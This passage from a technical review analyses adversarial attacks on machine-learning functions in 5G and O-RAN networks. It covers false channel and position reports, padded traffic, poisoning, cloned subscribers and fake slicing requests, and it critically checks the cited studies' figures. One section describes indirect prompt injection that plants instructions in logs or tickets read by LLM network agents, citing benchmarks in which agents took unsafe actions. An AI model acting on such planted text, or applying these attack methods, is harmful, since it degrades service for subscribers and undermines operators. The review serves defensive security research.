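Authentication does not prevent this, because it checks only the key on the SIM. Once connected, the phone encrypts the messages that carry its signal-strength reports and adds an integrity code, a short value that exposes any change in transit. It protects false reports in the same way. The network can therefore verify that a report came from that subscription and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it matches what the antenna measured. CQI reports travel in a lower-level control channel without these protections.

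The network could look for contradictions, such as a high reported CQI alongside the failed transmissions that an inflated value should cause. But the phone also reports which transmissions failed, so an attacker who controls the modem can falsify that too. Apruzzese and colleagues add that base stations treat these reports as trustworthy partly because checking them takes time, and the delay could cancel the benefit of predicting the CQI. They accept that verifying positions would stop attacks based on false coordinates, but warn that such checks require substantial resources and that attackers can defeat some of them.

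### Real traffic and real movement

An attacker can also mislead a model without sending any false numbers. Ordinary malware is enough to make compromised devices download files at chosen hours, pad their packets with filler or open needless connections. The network will count all of this activity correctly and the device reports will be true, so better checks on those reports would not help.

The formal condition assumes that the right answer stays the same, so it doesn't fit this route well. In the cell-sleep example, keeping the cell awake is the right decision until the attacker's traffic stops. The condition fits better where a model uses traffic to infer something else. For example, a slicing model might guess the type of application from the number and size of packets, and filler changes those without changing the application. One of the six case studies in the 2022 paper works much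 like this.

Models that predict a phone's next cell learn from the routes that phones have taken, so an attacker could influence them with real or simulated movement. The attacker could repeatedly drive a van full of phones along a chosen route. Every measurement would be true, but an anomaly detector might notice that the phones all travel together. Alternatively, a stationary phone near the border of two cells could vary its signal reports so that the network keeps handing it back and forth. The core network would then record genuine handovers of a phone that never moved. This only works between cells within radio range of the phone, so it could not simulate a trip across a city.

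### Text that reaches a language model

Fault-diagnosis agents based on large language models read logs, tickets and alarm descriptions, where an attacker might plant instructions for them to follow. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026), which favours such agents, warns that an adversary could "theoretically" hide instructions in a phone's crash report or in a system log message. No published test appears to cover the whole route from a mobile device through an operator's logs to an agent that manages the network, so the route is an inference, though there is evidence for its separate parts.

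Outside mobile networks, researchers have shown that outsiders can get text into logs and that agents act on it. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues used only a system's public interface to mislead the agents maintaining it into choosing harmful repairs. *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark for agents that debug cloud software, starts from the observation that applications typically log a user's input when it causes an error.

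In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine network tasks along with a ticket, alert, log or chat message that contained malicious text, such as a fake approval for a configuration change. Without defences, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5 per cent of 240 attack runs. The malicious text was already in place at the start, so the experiment did not test how easily a phone could put it there. It also used three small models from 2023 and 2024, and a much larger current model may behave quite differently.

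*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) describes an agent on a 5G testbed that reads handover events and logs, then proposes configuration changes for an operator to approve. In its test case, a phone switched repeatedly between cells. A compromised phone could produce the same pattern by sending false signal reports, so an attacker might influence such an agent without writing any text for it to read. This may be a more realistic danger than malicious text, because most of what a phone sends while connecting is codes and numbers. Crash reports and customer complaints leave more room for text, but only some operators will feed them to an agent.

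### Why not simply flood or jam the network?

Apruzzese and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker would target a model. First, access is open, so anyone with subscriptions can add devices cheaply. Second, SLAs include penalties for poor quality, so even a decline in the attacker's own service could give her grounds to complain to a regulator and cost the operator money. Several operators they interviewed acknowledged the risk. The paper leaves estimating the losses to future research.

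An attacker can disable a learned function by brute force, which takes less effort than working out how to fool it. Pirbhulal and colleagues list jamming and signalling storms among the main weaknesses and challenges of 5G, and regard distributed floods as one of the most significant concerns. Some of these attacks do not require a subscription. *Quantum-Augmented AI/ML for O-RAN* (2025) assumes an attacker who uses commercial software-defined radios to send forged messages before authentication. In its threat model, a flood of connection requests overwhelms the anomaly detectors on the near-real-time RIC and degrades the slices.

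SLA penalties also do not establish that an attacker would have reason to deceive the model. Flooding the network can breach an SLA just as well, and slices with individual guarantees are still uncommon. The operator pays the penalty to its customer, so the attacker gains only if she is that customer, works for a competitor or is extorting the operator.

Small, repeated lapses can still cost an operator money by breaching its contracts. Suppose an SLA requires low delay in 99.9 per cent of the minutes in a 30-day month, which allows about 43 bad minutes. An hour of jamming breaches the contract and brings engineers to the site. A misled controller that causes two bad minutes a day breaches it on day 22, and no single lapse is long enough to look like an attack. However, an attacker who controls only a device may not be able to tell whether she is causing two bad minutes a day or none.

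The table compares the methods. Its entries are judgements based on how each method works, because nobody has measured all six under the same conditions.

| Method | Cost to the attacker | Stealth | What remains after retraining | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False radio reports | Modem control or a programmable radio, plus valid SIMs | High if the changes are small | Nothing, unless the reports enter the training data | The device's cell and its neighbours |
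| Purposeful traffic | Ordinary malware or a rented botnet | High at normal volumes | An effect for as long as the data counts in training | Any cell with enough of the attacker's devices |
| Movement | A vehicle, or modem control near a cell border | Moderate | As for traffic | Cells along the route or at the border |
| Text for an agent | Possibly a single message | Uncertain; the log keeps a copy | Any wrong setting, until someone reverses it | As wide as the agent's authority |
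| Flooding | A rented botnet or a few radios | Low | Perhaps some distorted counters | From one cell to a whole network |
| Jamming | A transmitter near the site | Low; engineers can locate it | Perhaps some distorted measurements | Radio range |

Retraining helps the operator against evasion, because a new version of the model may respond differently to a trick that used to work, but it can also let in poisoned data. Suppose the cell in the earlier example, which sleeps when its forecast load is below 15 per cent, replaces its four-week average with three quarters of the old forecast plus one quarter of the latest load. If the attacker's devices push one night's load from 11 to 30 per cent, the forecast rises from 11 to 15.75 and the cell stays on the following week. A week later the forecast is about 14.6 and the cell sleeps again, but four weeks after the peak the forecast is still 1.5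 points too high. An attacker who repeats the download every other week can keep the cell awake most of the time. Ericsson's *Securing an open AI-driven mobile network* adds that poisoning and input manipulation are hard to detect because models change with new data even when there is no attack. Ericsson sells network equipment and has an interest in the subject, but the difficulty follows from how retraining works.

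So the objection holds for an attacker who wants to take a cell out of service immediately. Attacking through the model makes sense only for a patient attacker who wants lasting damage that looks like poor engineering and accepts not knowing whether the attack is working.

### How FRAME scores a botnet

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a method for ranking such attacks for a particular system. A developer who knows the system answers a questionnaire about it and about one type of attacker. For each possible attack, the method multiplies the ratings of the conditions the attack requires, so a single impossible condition makes the product zero. It rescales this product to between 0 and 1 to get the attack's feasibility, then multiplies the feasibility by a success rate from published experiments to get the likelihood. The final score is the likelihood times the impact times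 ten. An attack with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.9 and an impact of 0.9 would score 6.48 out of 10.

One of the six systems they assessed was an O-RAN application that finds devices with unusually poor service and steers their traffic. The attacker was a malicious device or a group of them, such as a botnet, that sends manipulated traffic patterns. These attacks ranked highest:

| Attack | How it would work | Score |
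|---|---|---|
| Backdoor poisoning | Harmless-looking traffic teaches the model to react to a hidden trigger | 7.0 |
| General poisoning | Similar traffic gradually distorts the model's priorities | 6.414 |
| Evasion by trial and error | Devices vary their traffic and observe the steering decisions | 5.542 |
| Evasion with a substitute model | The attacker develops the traffic patterns on a model of her own | 5.385 |
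| Slowing the model down | Traffic patterns make each decision take more computing time | 3.438 |

Poisoning ranked above evasion for the traffic-steering system. In the same study's assessments of an e-mail filter, an image-ranking system and a product-review system, evasion by trial and error ranked first. The developers of the traffic-steering system agreed with its ranking, and three experts on attacks against machine learning gave the ranking 10 out of 10.

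Those endorsements are weaker than they sound, because the reviewers judged a ranking they had already seen and nobody carried out the attacks. The success rates come from a collection of publications, 56 per cent of which concern computer vision. When the collection has no close match for a system, FRAME uses results from less similar systems. A language model extracted the records, and a manual check of 50 of them gave an average accuracy of 0.8. A score of 7.0 is therefore a reason to examine poisoning first, but it does not mean that poisoning has a 70 per cent chance of success.

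FRAME's attacker also has advantages that the device-only attacker lacks. Four of the five attacks require data similar enough to the operator's to train a substitute model, and evasion by trial and error requires seeing the steering decisions. A botnet could infer some of those decisions by comparing the service its many devices receive. The experts suggested adding a question to the questionnaire about how many attempts an attack needs, because repeated probing may alert the operator.

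### Devices in O-RAN threat catalogues

O-RAN threat analyses have recognised devices as attackers for years. Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, distinguish what an attacker can access from what the attacker knows, and include the device as an attacker that manipulates its own data and is affected by the model's decisions. *Evaluating the Security of Open Radio Access Networks* (2022) ranks the device as the least privileged attacker because it only consumes the network's services, but warns that the number of devices creates a vast attack surface. Some later work focuses on attackers with more access. For example, *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) mentions fake devices and jammers but studies malicious xApps, which can alter stored data directly.

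The O-RAN Alliance maintains a threat and risk assessment, one of four main security documents that ETSI and its North American counterpart ATIS published in 2025 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026). *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces* reports that 60 per cent of the risks the alliance's security group had found by 2024 concerned denial of service and performance. That share does not measure how seriously the group takes misled models, because a model's bad scheduling decision and a flood of traffic can both appear as poor performance.

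Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, combined the O-RAN Alliance's threat model with published attacks, defences and known software flaws in one searchable database. They found little or no experimental work on the dozens of threats listed for the distributed unit, the part of the base station that schedules radio resources and receives devices' CQI reports. The database classifies threats by the component or interface they target and has no category for the attacker, so an operator cannot directly search it for threats that could come from a phone.

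## Attack tests on public datasets

Threat catalogues list possible attacks, and FRAME estimates how likely they are to work, but researchers need a model to attack before they can measure the effect. Operators and vendors rarely share theirs with outsiders, so academic groups usually train their own on public data. These tests measure how much a manipulated input changes a model's output. They reveal much less about what customers would notice, because recorded data does not change in response to the model's mistakes.

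### Three radio models in 2020

*Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens* (Usama, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on three models, one from each of the three kinds of machine learning. All three models work in the physical layer, the part of a radio system that turns data into signals and back. The researchers chose this layer because it had open models and accessible datasets.

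The supervised model recognises a signal's modulation, the pattern of changes in the radio wave that carries the bits. With full knowledge of the model, the attackers calculated small disturbances that clearly lowered its accuracy. The unsupervised model is a pair of neural networks that replaces the conventional transmitter and receiver. To attack this model, they adjusted random noise until the values inside the receiving network were as high as possible. Adding the resulting noise to the radio channel often caused more errors than ordinary jamming.

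For reinforcement learning, Usama and colleagues attacked a similar pair whose transmitter learns from feedback. This was the only black-box test of the three. They reused 200 disturbances that had worked on the unsupervised pair and applied them from round 200 to round 400 of a 600-round exchange. The receiver's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to nearly 80 per cent and then recovered. They attribute the recovery to the feedback and the system's continued learning. But the disturbances stopped at round 400, so even a receiver that had stopped learning would have improved then. The recovery still suggests that the attack caused no lasting damage.

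None of these models manages a network. The attacker adds a signal to the channel, as a jammer does, and needs no subscription. Usama and colleagues also note that much research in the field relies on synthetic data and that few learned models run in operating mobile networks. They attacked models under favourable laboratory conditions and expect models in real networks to be more vulnerable. Those models could also be less vulnerable, because an unpredictable radio channel makes the attacker's calculations harder too.

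### Editing the record instead of the phone

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to test attacks by someone who controls only devices. This is difficult with a recorded dataset because the phones' behavior has already been captured. They therefore edited the raw record as if the phones had behaved differently, then recomputed the model's inputs from it. To simulate a phone that pads its packets, for example, they added bytes to the recorded packets, corrected the checksums and recalculated the traffic statistics. Each edit had to stay within what a device can control and keep the record consistent.

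They applied the method to six functions, each with its own public dataset:

| Function | Dataset | Samples | Model | Accuracy before the attack | Defence tested against devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing from traffic flows | CTU13, real campus traffic | 5.5 million | Random forest | 0.99 | Defensive distillation |
| CQI prediction | ElasticMon, synthetic 5G reports | 27,000 | Random forest | 0.95 | Adversarial training; removing inputs |
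| Online CQI prediction | Irish 5G, real operator data | 2,400 | LSTM | Measured as error only | None |
| Modulation recognition | RML2016.10a, synthetic signals | 120,000 | Random forest; deep network | 0.82; 0.72 | None |
| Power allocation | PA-mMIMO, synthetic positions | 335,000 | Deep network | Measured as spectral efficiency | None |
| Slicing from internal indicators | DeepSlice, synthetic | 63,000 | Deep network | 1.00 | None |

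A random forest is a collection of decision trees whose results the program combines. It is an older and simpler method than deep learning.

### Padded traffic

An operator might want to give a person's browsing a better network slice than an automatic update check. A model can use flow records, which summarise each connection by its duration, ports, packets and bytes, to distinguish the two. Apruzzese and colleagues trained such models on traffic captured at a university in 2013. Their attacker controls six machines and pads each packet they send with up to 300 random bytes.

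The padding had little effect on how the model classified traffic from three of the machines, but a large effect for the other three. An attacker who cannot see the model's output would not know which machines were useful, and could only add more machines. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that wrong classifications could affect the whole network because the operator uses them to allocate resources, but they did not simulate that allocation.

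In the poisoning test, they put padded flows into the training data, retrained the model and tested it on everyone's normal traffic. Performance across the network began to fall once padded flows had replaced at least half of the six machines' own flows. Even at the highest replacement rate, padded flows made up at most about 5 per cent of the training data. The paper also puts the six machines at about 5 per cent of the hosts, but it describes a campus network of almost 300 hosts, of which six would be only about 2 per cent.

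The accuracy of 0.99 is high partly because more than 95 per cent of the flows are background traffic. A model that labelled every flow "background" would score above 0.95. The F1 score, which falls when a model misses active connections or labels background traffic as active, was 0.81.

Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's confidence scores instead of on plain labels, did not stop either attack. Apruzzese and colleagues report that it slightly improved normal accuracy, and give 0.97 as the ratio of the old accuracy to the new. With an old accuracy of 0.99, the new one would be 1.02, which is impossible, so one of the figures must be wrong or refer to another measure.

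### False channel reports

Radio conditions may change before a phone's next CQI report arrives, so a base station can predict the CQI. In the ElasticMon test, a random forest makes the prediction from 16 measurements, including signal strength and the numbers of packets and bytes. Replacing the reported signal strength with a random value from the dataset reduced accuracy considerably. Raising the packet count or the byte count alone had no effect, even by ten standard deviations. Raising both reduced accuracy, and small increases reduced it more than large ones. This may be because a random forest compares its inputs with fixed thresholds, so a small increase can lead to a branch that a large one skips.

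Adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples labelled with the right answers to the training set, protected the model against all four versions of the attack and reduced normal accuracy by about 1 per cent. Removing the manipulated inputs, including the reported signal strength, from the model stopped the attacks completely with a similar loss of accuracy. In both cases the defenders knew exactly which inputs the attacker would change, and removal cannot fail under that assumption. The small loss of accuracy after removal is more informative, because it implies that the remaining inputs carried nearly the same information as the reported signal strength.

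The online version uses a neural network that predicts the next CQI from the last 30 and keeps updating itself as reports arrive. The data came from a major Irish mobile operator, with one report per second. For ten minutes, the attacker's phone sent one false report a minute. A false CQI of 0, the lowest possible value, increased the accumulated error much more than a false value within 3 of the true one.

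Ten false reports can do this because each one stays in the model's input for the next 30 predictions. Together they can affect 300 of the roughly 600 predictions made in ten minutes, and the model also learns from the false reports when it updates itself. Apruzzese and colleagues didn't test a defence because they saw no obvious way to protect a continually learning model without making its normal predictions worse. A filter could flag a single 0 between two high values, but it would sometimes reject a genuine loss of signal.

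The choice of recordings limits this result. The group left out a stationary streaming session because its CQI never changed, and left out downloads recorded while driving because the model never predicted them well. Each remaining recording also had its own model, so a phone's false reports affected only the predictions for that phone.

### A deep network and a random forest on the same task

Modulation recognition is the only one of the six functions on which Apruzzese and colleagues tested two models. Each model reads 256 numbers that describe a short piece of signal. The attacker, who cannot know exactly how the base station will measure the signal, changes 25, 50 or 100 of these numbers at random. In a worst case, the attacker happens to change the 25 that matter most.

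The random forest started with higher accuracy and lost less of it under attack, but both models failed under large random changes. The white-box attack by Usama and colleagues on the same dataset did far more damage to a similar deep network. This single comparison gives an operator a reason to test a simple model alongside a deep one, but it does not show that random forests are generally safer.

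The relevance to 5G is doubtful. 5G sends much of its data with quadrature amplitude modulation, which varies the strength and phase of the wave. Apruzzese and colleagues say they kept only digital modulations, but their six types include wideband FM, which is analogue, and omit the dataset's two quadrature amplitude types. A 5G base station also sets the modulation each phone uses, so it has little need to infer it.

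### A slicing model that no device could fool

The sixth function also assigns slices, but it uses indicators such as the permitted packet delay and loss rate, the type of service and the time of day. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that an attacker with a phone can choose only when to connect. They tried every combination of day and hour, and none changed the deep network's choice of slice. They call the system secure by design against such attackers.

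This depends on what a phone can influence. The inputs also include the device category, which a phone declares to the network when it connects. An attacker who controls the modem could declare a false category, which the test did not cover. The perfect accuracy before the attack suggests that a fixed rule determines the labels from the inputs, in which case an engineer could use that rule instead of the model.

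In another test, the attacker had access inside the network. Even small changes to the permitted delay reduced accuracy, while changing the loss rate had no effect. Adversarial training gave little protection. Removing both inputs stopped the attack but cut normal accuracy by a third. The same defense had barely affected the CQI model's accuracy, so the effect of removing an input depends on whether the remaining ones can replace it.

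### One false position

Power allocation is the only one of the six tests that measures the service customers would receive. It concerns massive MIMO, in which a base station uses many antennas to serve several phones on the same frequencies at once. The simulated network has four base stations with 100 antennas each, and each base station serves five phones. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2022), in *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning*, describe the calculation that the model replaces. For phone k, the ratio of useful signal to interference and noise is

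γₖ = pₖaₖ / (interference + noise)

where pₖ is the power that the base station spends on the phone and aₖ is the strength of the radio path between them. The power spent on every other phone adds to the interference. The five powers in a cell may total at most 500 milliwatts. Within that limit, the calculation maximises the product of all 20 ratios, which discourages it from starving a phone with a weak signal.

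The phones may move before the exact calculation finishes. A neural network trained on solved examples is much faster. It takes the coordinates of all 20 phones (40 numbers) and returns the powers for one cell.

In the test by Apruzzese and colleagues, a stationary phone reported false positions. The attacker guessed that a phone farther from the base station would receive more power, so the reported position moved away from the station in eight steps. The test measured spectral efficiency, the amount of data the network can send to a phone per second for each unit of radio spectrum, which grows with log₂(1 + γₖ). Spectral efficiency rose by about 3 per cent for the attacking phone and fell by 3 to 20 per cent for the four others in its cell. It changed only slightly for phones in neighbouring cells.

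The losses can exceed the gain because of the logarithm. Suppose two phones each have 100 milliwatts, and the false position shifts 20 from the one with a weak signal to the lying phone. If the lying phone's ratio was 63, it rises to 75.6, and log₂(1 + γ) rises from 6 to about 6.26, a gain of 4 per cent. If the other phone's ratio was 1, it falls to 0.8, and log₂(1 + γ) falls from 1 to about 0.85, a loss of 15 per cent. The product of the two ratios falls from 63 to about 60.5, so the allocation is worse by the operator's own standard. This example ignores changes in interference, which would add to the other phone's loss.

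When a phone in another cell also reported a false position, the pattern became harder to predict. The average in a cell could fall or rise slightly. The two attacking phones gained at the expense of others, and spectral efficiency declined across the whole network.

### Wrong outputs and correct outputs on false input

Apruzzese and colleagues noted that the network gave the right answer for the positions it received, whereas attacks usually aim to make a model give a wrong answer. The new allocation would have been appropriate if the phone had really been at the reported position, so the harm came only from the false position.

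Adversarial training cannot correct for a falsely reported position. Suppose a phone 40 metres from the base station reports a position 140 metres away. The defender could add this case to the training set, with the allocation for 40 metres as the right answer. But an honest phone at the reported position would send the same coordinates and need the allocation for 140 metres. The model cannot return different outputs for identical inputs, so training it to correct the false report would make it give the honest phone the wrong allocation.

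*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) tests very small shifts in position on networks trained on the same dataset. The attacker can alter the position data of all 20 phones, for instance with a nearby transmitter that imitates navigation satellites. The attack counts as successful if the network allocates more than the 500 milliwatts available. When the attacker had full knowledge of the larger of two networks, shifts of 28 centimetres calculated to cause this succeeded in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for random shifts of the same size.

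These outputs are clearly wrong, because a phone that moves 28 centimetres needs practically the same power as before and the base station cannot exceed its power limit. Adversarial training can therefore give the network a consistent correct answer to learn. In the 2022 study, it reduced the attack's success rate against the smaller network from 58 per cent to 13 per cent or less in one configuration. Against the larger network, the rate fell from 91 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent. A fixed rule that scales the powers down to the limit helped only partly, because it corrects the total but not the distorted division among the phones.

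Success depended heavily on knowledge of the model. In the 2021 study, an attacker without access to the larger network calculated the shifts on the smaller one. With one method of aiming the antennas, this succeeded in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for random shifts. With another, calculated and random shifts both succeeded in 9 per cent. Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation*, looked for a single set of shifts that would work in many situations, which is more practical for an attacker who cannot recalculate each time. Their attacks succeeded in up to 60 per cent of cases with full knowledge of the model and up to 40 per cent without it.

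Random shifts of 57 centimetres caused 22 per cent of the larger network's allocations to exceed the limit. Satellite positioning is typically wrong by up to a couple of metres, so the network might often fail in ordinary use, even without an attacker. Adversarial training removed the failures from random shifts at the distances tested, up to 42 centimetres.

This instability also casts some doubt on the claim that the network responded correctly to the false position. Apruzzese and colleagues moved the reported position by up to 300, presumably metres, and say that it stayed within the cell. Manoj and colleagues describe each cell as a square with 250-metre sides and the base station in the middle, so even the corners are only about 177 metres from the base station. Some reported positions may therefore have been outside the area on which the network had trained. An operator could check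 this response by running the slow, exact calculation on both the true and false positions. The difference between the two results is the effect of the false position, and any remaining difference from the network's output is the network's own error.

Apruzzese and colleagues were surprised that one phone sending false data could do about as much harm as the black-box attack by Manoj and colleagues, which altered all 20 positions. They say the earlier attacks reduced spectral efficiency by up to 60 per cent with full knowledge and 20 per cent without. But the 2021 paper by Manoj and colleagues counts allocations above the power limit and does not report spectral efficiency, so the comparison does not hold.

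The exact calculation uses the strength of the radio paths, which the base station estimates from signals that the phones transmit. The neural network needs only positions, which makes it fast and convenient but replaces the base station's measurement with a number that software on a phone can fake. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the choice of input, and a conventional program that used reported positions would have the same problem.

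Manoj and colleagues suggest that a base station might detect large falsifications of a phone's reported position by comparing the report with its own rough estimate. This check could catch a false position that is off by 100 metres, and adversarial training can handle one that is off by 28 centimetres. False positions that are off by a few metres or tens of metres may escape both, depending on how accurate the base station's estimate is. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) proposes a second neural network that cleans the inputs, so that the operator need not retrain the first. The second network is designed for subtle disturbances and would probably not alter a plausible but false position.

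### How far the six tests can be trusted

Because the datasets are public, other groups can repeat the tests, and Apruzzese and colleagues could not shape the data to suit their attacks. They recomputed the inputs from edited records, which is more realistic than changing the inputs directly. For example, when they altered the reported signal strength, they also updated the related measure of signal quality.

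The data is weaker, because only two of the six datasets contain real measurements. One was collected on a wired and wireless campus network long before 5G, and the other is the smallest of the six. The models are research prototypes, and operators may use different inputs and additional checks. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this and do not claim that every deployed model is vulnerable. Two of the three tests on traffic and channel reports used only a random forest, so they give no direct evidence about deep networks.

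A recording also stays the same whatever the model does, so the tests leave out feedback such as the drop in throughput after a low CQI report, which might change the model's next prediction. Except for those on power allocation, the tests also stop at the model's output, so they don't show whether a prediction error would lead to a broken SLA once other parts of the network acted on it.

The evasion tests on flows, CQI and modulation mostly spoiled decisions about the attacker's own devices. Only the poisoning test and the false positions measurably affected other subscribers. Those two results are the most relevant to an operator, and neither came with a defence that worked.

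The paper concludes that device-only attacks can break five of the six systems. That count combines very different results, since the group could protect the CQI predictor with almost no drawbacks but had no remedy for power allocation. The paper also reports that operators acknowledged the risk in interviews, but it doesn't say how many there were or what they were asked. Their agreement supports the idea that the scenarios are plausible but adds nothing to the measurements.

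### Later studies and shared datasets

Some later dataset studies assume the attacker has more access than a phone would. In *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) simulated a base station in central Boston and trained a linear model to predict how much a signal weakens on its way to each user. The inputs include the user's position, the signal's angles and its time of arrival. A white-box attack on nearly all the records raised the mean squared error by 33 per cent, from 38.5 to 51.4. A phone could falsify its own position, but it could not freely set all its other inputs, let alone those of every other user.

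A second model detected the manipulated records with 98 per cent accuracy, and removing them brought the error back to its original level. Legashev and colleagues had trained the detector on examples of the same attack, so the figure does not show how well it would detect a different one. They also measured the error after removal only on the remaining records, whereas a live base station would still need a way to handle the phones whose records had been removed.

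*Breaking Boundaries* (2023), a study of wireless traffic forecasting, deliberately assumes an extreme case in which the attacker knows the forecasting system well and can alter the data of several base stations at chosen times. The rationale is that a model that withstands this attacker should withstand weaker ones, which makes the attack a useful stress test. But a failure would not show that compromised devices could cause the same damage, because they can only add traffic to a cell's count and cannot edit the count directly.

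In *On Attacking Future 5G Networks with Adversarial Examples*, Zolotukhin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed the published attacks and asked which ones an outsider could carry out. For most radio functions, an outsider cannot see the model's output and would have to train a substitute model on similar data or find a disturbance that works for many inputs. Intrusion detection is an exception, because an outsider can see whether the network blocks a connection.

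The survey is more sceptical about poisoning than Apruzzese and colleagues are. It accepts that devices could send false data into a training set, but argues that this would succeed only if the operator's data processing had a major flaw, such as reliance on an untrusted source. The slicing test needed no break-in because its model retrained on traffic from valid subscribers, as many forecasting systems would. The disagreement is largely about whether an operator should treat its own customers' traffic as a trusted source.

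Zolotukhin and colleagues also list ten datasets that researchers use for mobile-network models. At least two contain Wi-Fi traffic, and another contains motion-sensor and video recordings of people's activities. The list includes three of the six datasets in the device-only tests and the simulator that Legashev and colleagues used. When several papers find the same weakness in models trained on the same simulated positions or signals, they confirm that the attack works on that dataset. Operators still have to find out whether the attack works on their own data.

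## Simulated attacks on models shared by many users

Unlike a recording, a simulated network changes in response to the model's decisions, and it can include thousands of honest subscribers alongside the attacker's devices. Researchers have simulated attacks on mobility prediction, slicing, traffic steering, traffic forecasting and channel feedback. Most of these studies report large losses, but an operator would need to do some arithmetic before using several of the figures.

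### Cloned subscribers that jump between cells

NWDAF can predict where a phone will go next so that the network can prepare the right cell in advance. In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024), Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues, from Lund University and Ericsson, simulated attacks on such a predictor. They knew of no operator that had released movement data, so they generated their own with an Ericsson simulator, using the real layout of the Indian operator Airtel's base stations.

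The simulation included 10,000 subscribers for each of three kinds of movement: office workers who commute, taxi drivers who travel to random destinations and street vendors who wander around one area. Each kind had its own prediction models, trained on four simulated days and tested on the fifth. Whenever a phone connected to a new base station, the models had to predict both the next station and roughly how long the phone would stay. Their inputs included the last four stations, the connection times, the signal strength and the subscriber's identity. An automatic tool selected the models, all of which were collections of decision trees, not deep networks. Without an attack, the models were right in 75.2 per cent of cases for office workers, 44.8 per cent for taxi drivers and 37.6 per cent for street vendors.

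The attacker gives several devices the same subscriber identity. In the most effective version, two phones with a shared identity sit near different base stations. One connects while the other stays silent, and then they swap. The network records one subscriber moving between the stations, sometimes faster than anyone could travel, although neither phone has moved. Groups of five or ten clones did less damage because only one phone in each group is active at a time. The team also tried carrying a batch of phones along a route, a method someone had already used to fake a traffic jam on Google Maps. It had little effect and slightly raised the taxi model's accuracy, because the phones were easier to predict than the taxis.

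To clone a SIM, the attacker needs its secret key, not just control of a device. She can extract keys from cards she has bought or steal them from an operator, as in the SK Telecom breach.

### What the fall from 75 to 40 per cent means

With 100 hostile devices, average accuracy for office workers fell from 75 to 40 per cent because the test now included the hostile devices' connections, which the model mostly predicted wrongly. Al Atiiq and colleagues saw no noticeable change in accuracy for the legitimate subscribers. The model stayed the same throughout the attack and based each prediction on the subscriber's own history, so one subscriber's jumps could not affect the prediction for another.

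If h is the hostile share of all connections and a is the model's accuracy on them, then

accuracy = 0.752(1 − h) + ah

If the model got every hostile connection wrong, a is zero. An accuracy of 40 per cent then requires 1 − h = 0.40 / 0.752 = 0.53, so about 47 per cent of all connections were hostile. If the model got some of them right, the share must have been higher.

A hundred devices can produce that much data because they keep reconnecting all day. The paper lists 142,560 connections from 200 devices working in pairs, which is close to one a minute for each of the 100 shared identities over a whole day. The 10,000 office workers made 110,811 connections, or about 11 each, so one cloned identity produced as many as nearly 130 workers. By these counts, 100 devices would supply 39 per cent of the connections and could lower accuracy only to about 46 per cent, so the accuracy test probably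 used a somewhat different mix.

The fall therefore reflects the share of hostile data rather than a corresponding decline in service. If each subscriber had been counted once, the average would have fallen only from 75.2 to about 74.8 per cent, because the 100 devices account for 50 of the more than 10,000 identities.

### Retraining and the clustering defence

Al Atiiq and colleagues expect the main harm to come later, from retraining. An operator who sees accuracy collapse may conclude that people have started to move differently and retrain the model on recent data. That data would include the jumps, so the retrained model might predict badly for everyone. The researchers did not retrain a model to test this.

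Retraining on the clones' data could plausibly worsen predictions for other subscribers. In the slicing test by Apruzzese and colleagues, padded flows made up at most about 5 per cent of the training data but worsened results across the network, and the hostile share here could be far larger. However, the mobility models use the subscriber's identity and most-used base station as inputs, which might allow the decision trees to separate the clones from everyone else. An operator who checked which subscribers the model was getting wrong would also have little reason to retrain.

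To keep the jumps out of the training data, the team used K-means clustering, which groups records around a chosen number of centres. It repeatedly assigns each record to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its records. With two centres, it separated the hostile devices from the legitimate ones. This was easy because the clones swapped on a fixed schedule, so their connections all lasted the same time, while a real person's connection times vary.

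An attacker could vary the times too. Al Atiiq and colleagues point out that longer connections mean fewer jumps and so a smaller effect on the average. They do not establish how well an attacker could balance varied times against that loss of effect. They illustrate the separation with one legitimate and one hostile device and do not report how often subscribers would be wrongly excluded. K-means with two centres produces two groups even on a day without an attack, so an operator would need other evidence that one group is hostile. A fixed rule that flags impossibly fast journeys could provide that evidence for jumps between distant cells, but not between neighbouring ones.

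### Fake requests for radio resources

Slicing is a more direct target because the users compete for the same capacity. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) simulated a base station with 11 resource blocks and three ordinary users. Each user sent a request every two slots on average, and a slot lasted 0.23 milliseconds. Each request had a priority weight from 1 to 5, which the base station earned as a reward for serving it.

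The controller used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q, estimates the total future reward from taking a certain action in a certain state. After every action, the controller corrects the entry:

Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Here r is the reward it has just received, Q′ is its best estimate for the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α sets how far one result moves the estimate.

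The attacker cannot see this table, so she trains a substitute, or surrogate, model. The attack runs as follows:

1. She listens to the radio spectrum and estimates how many blocks are free.
2. Her own Q-learning program chooses how many blocks to request.
3. She sends a fake request with the highest priority weight and the lowest possible demand for transmit and processing power, so that a shortage of either is unlikely to block it.
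4. If the base station grants the request, her program counts a success and updates its table.

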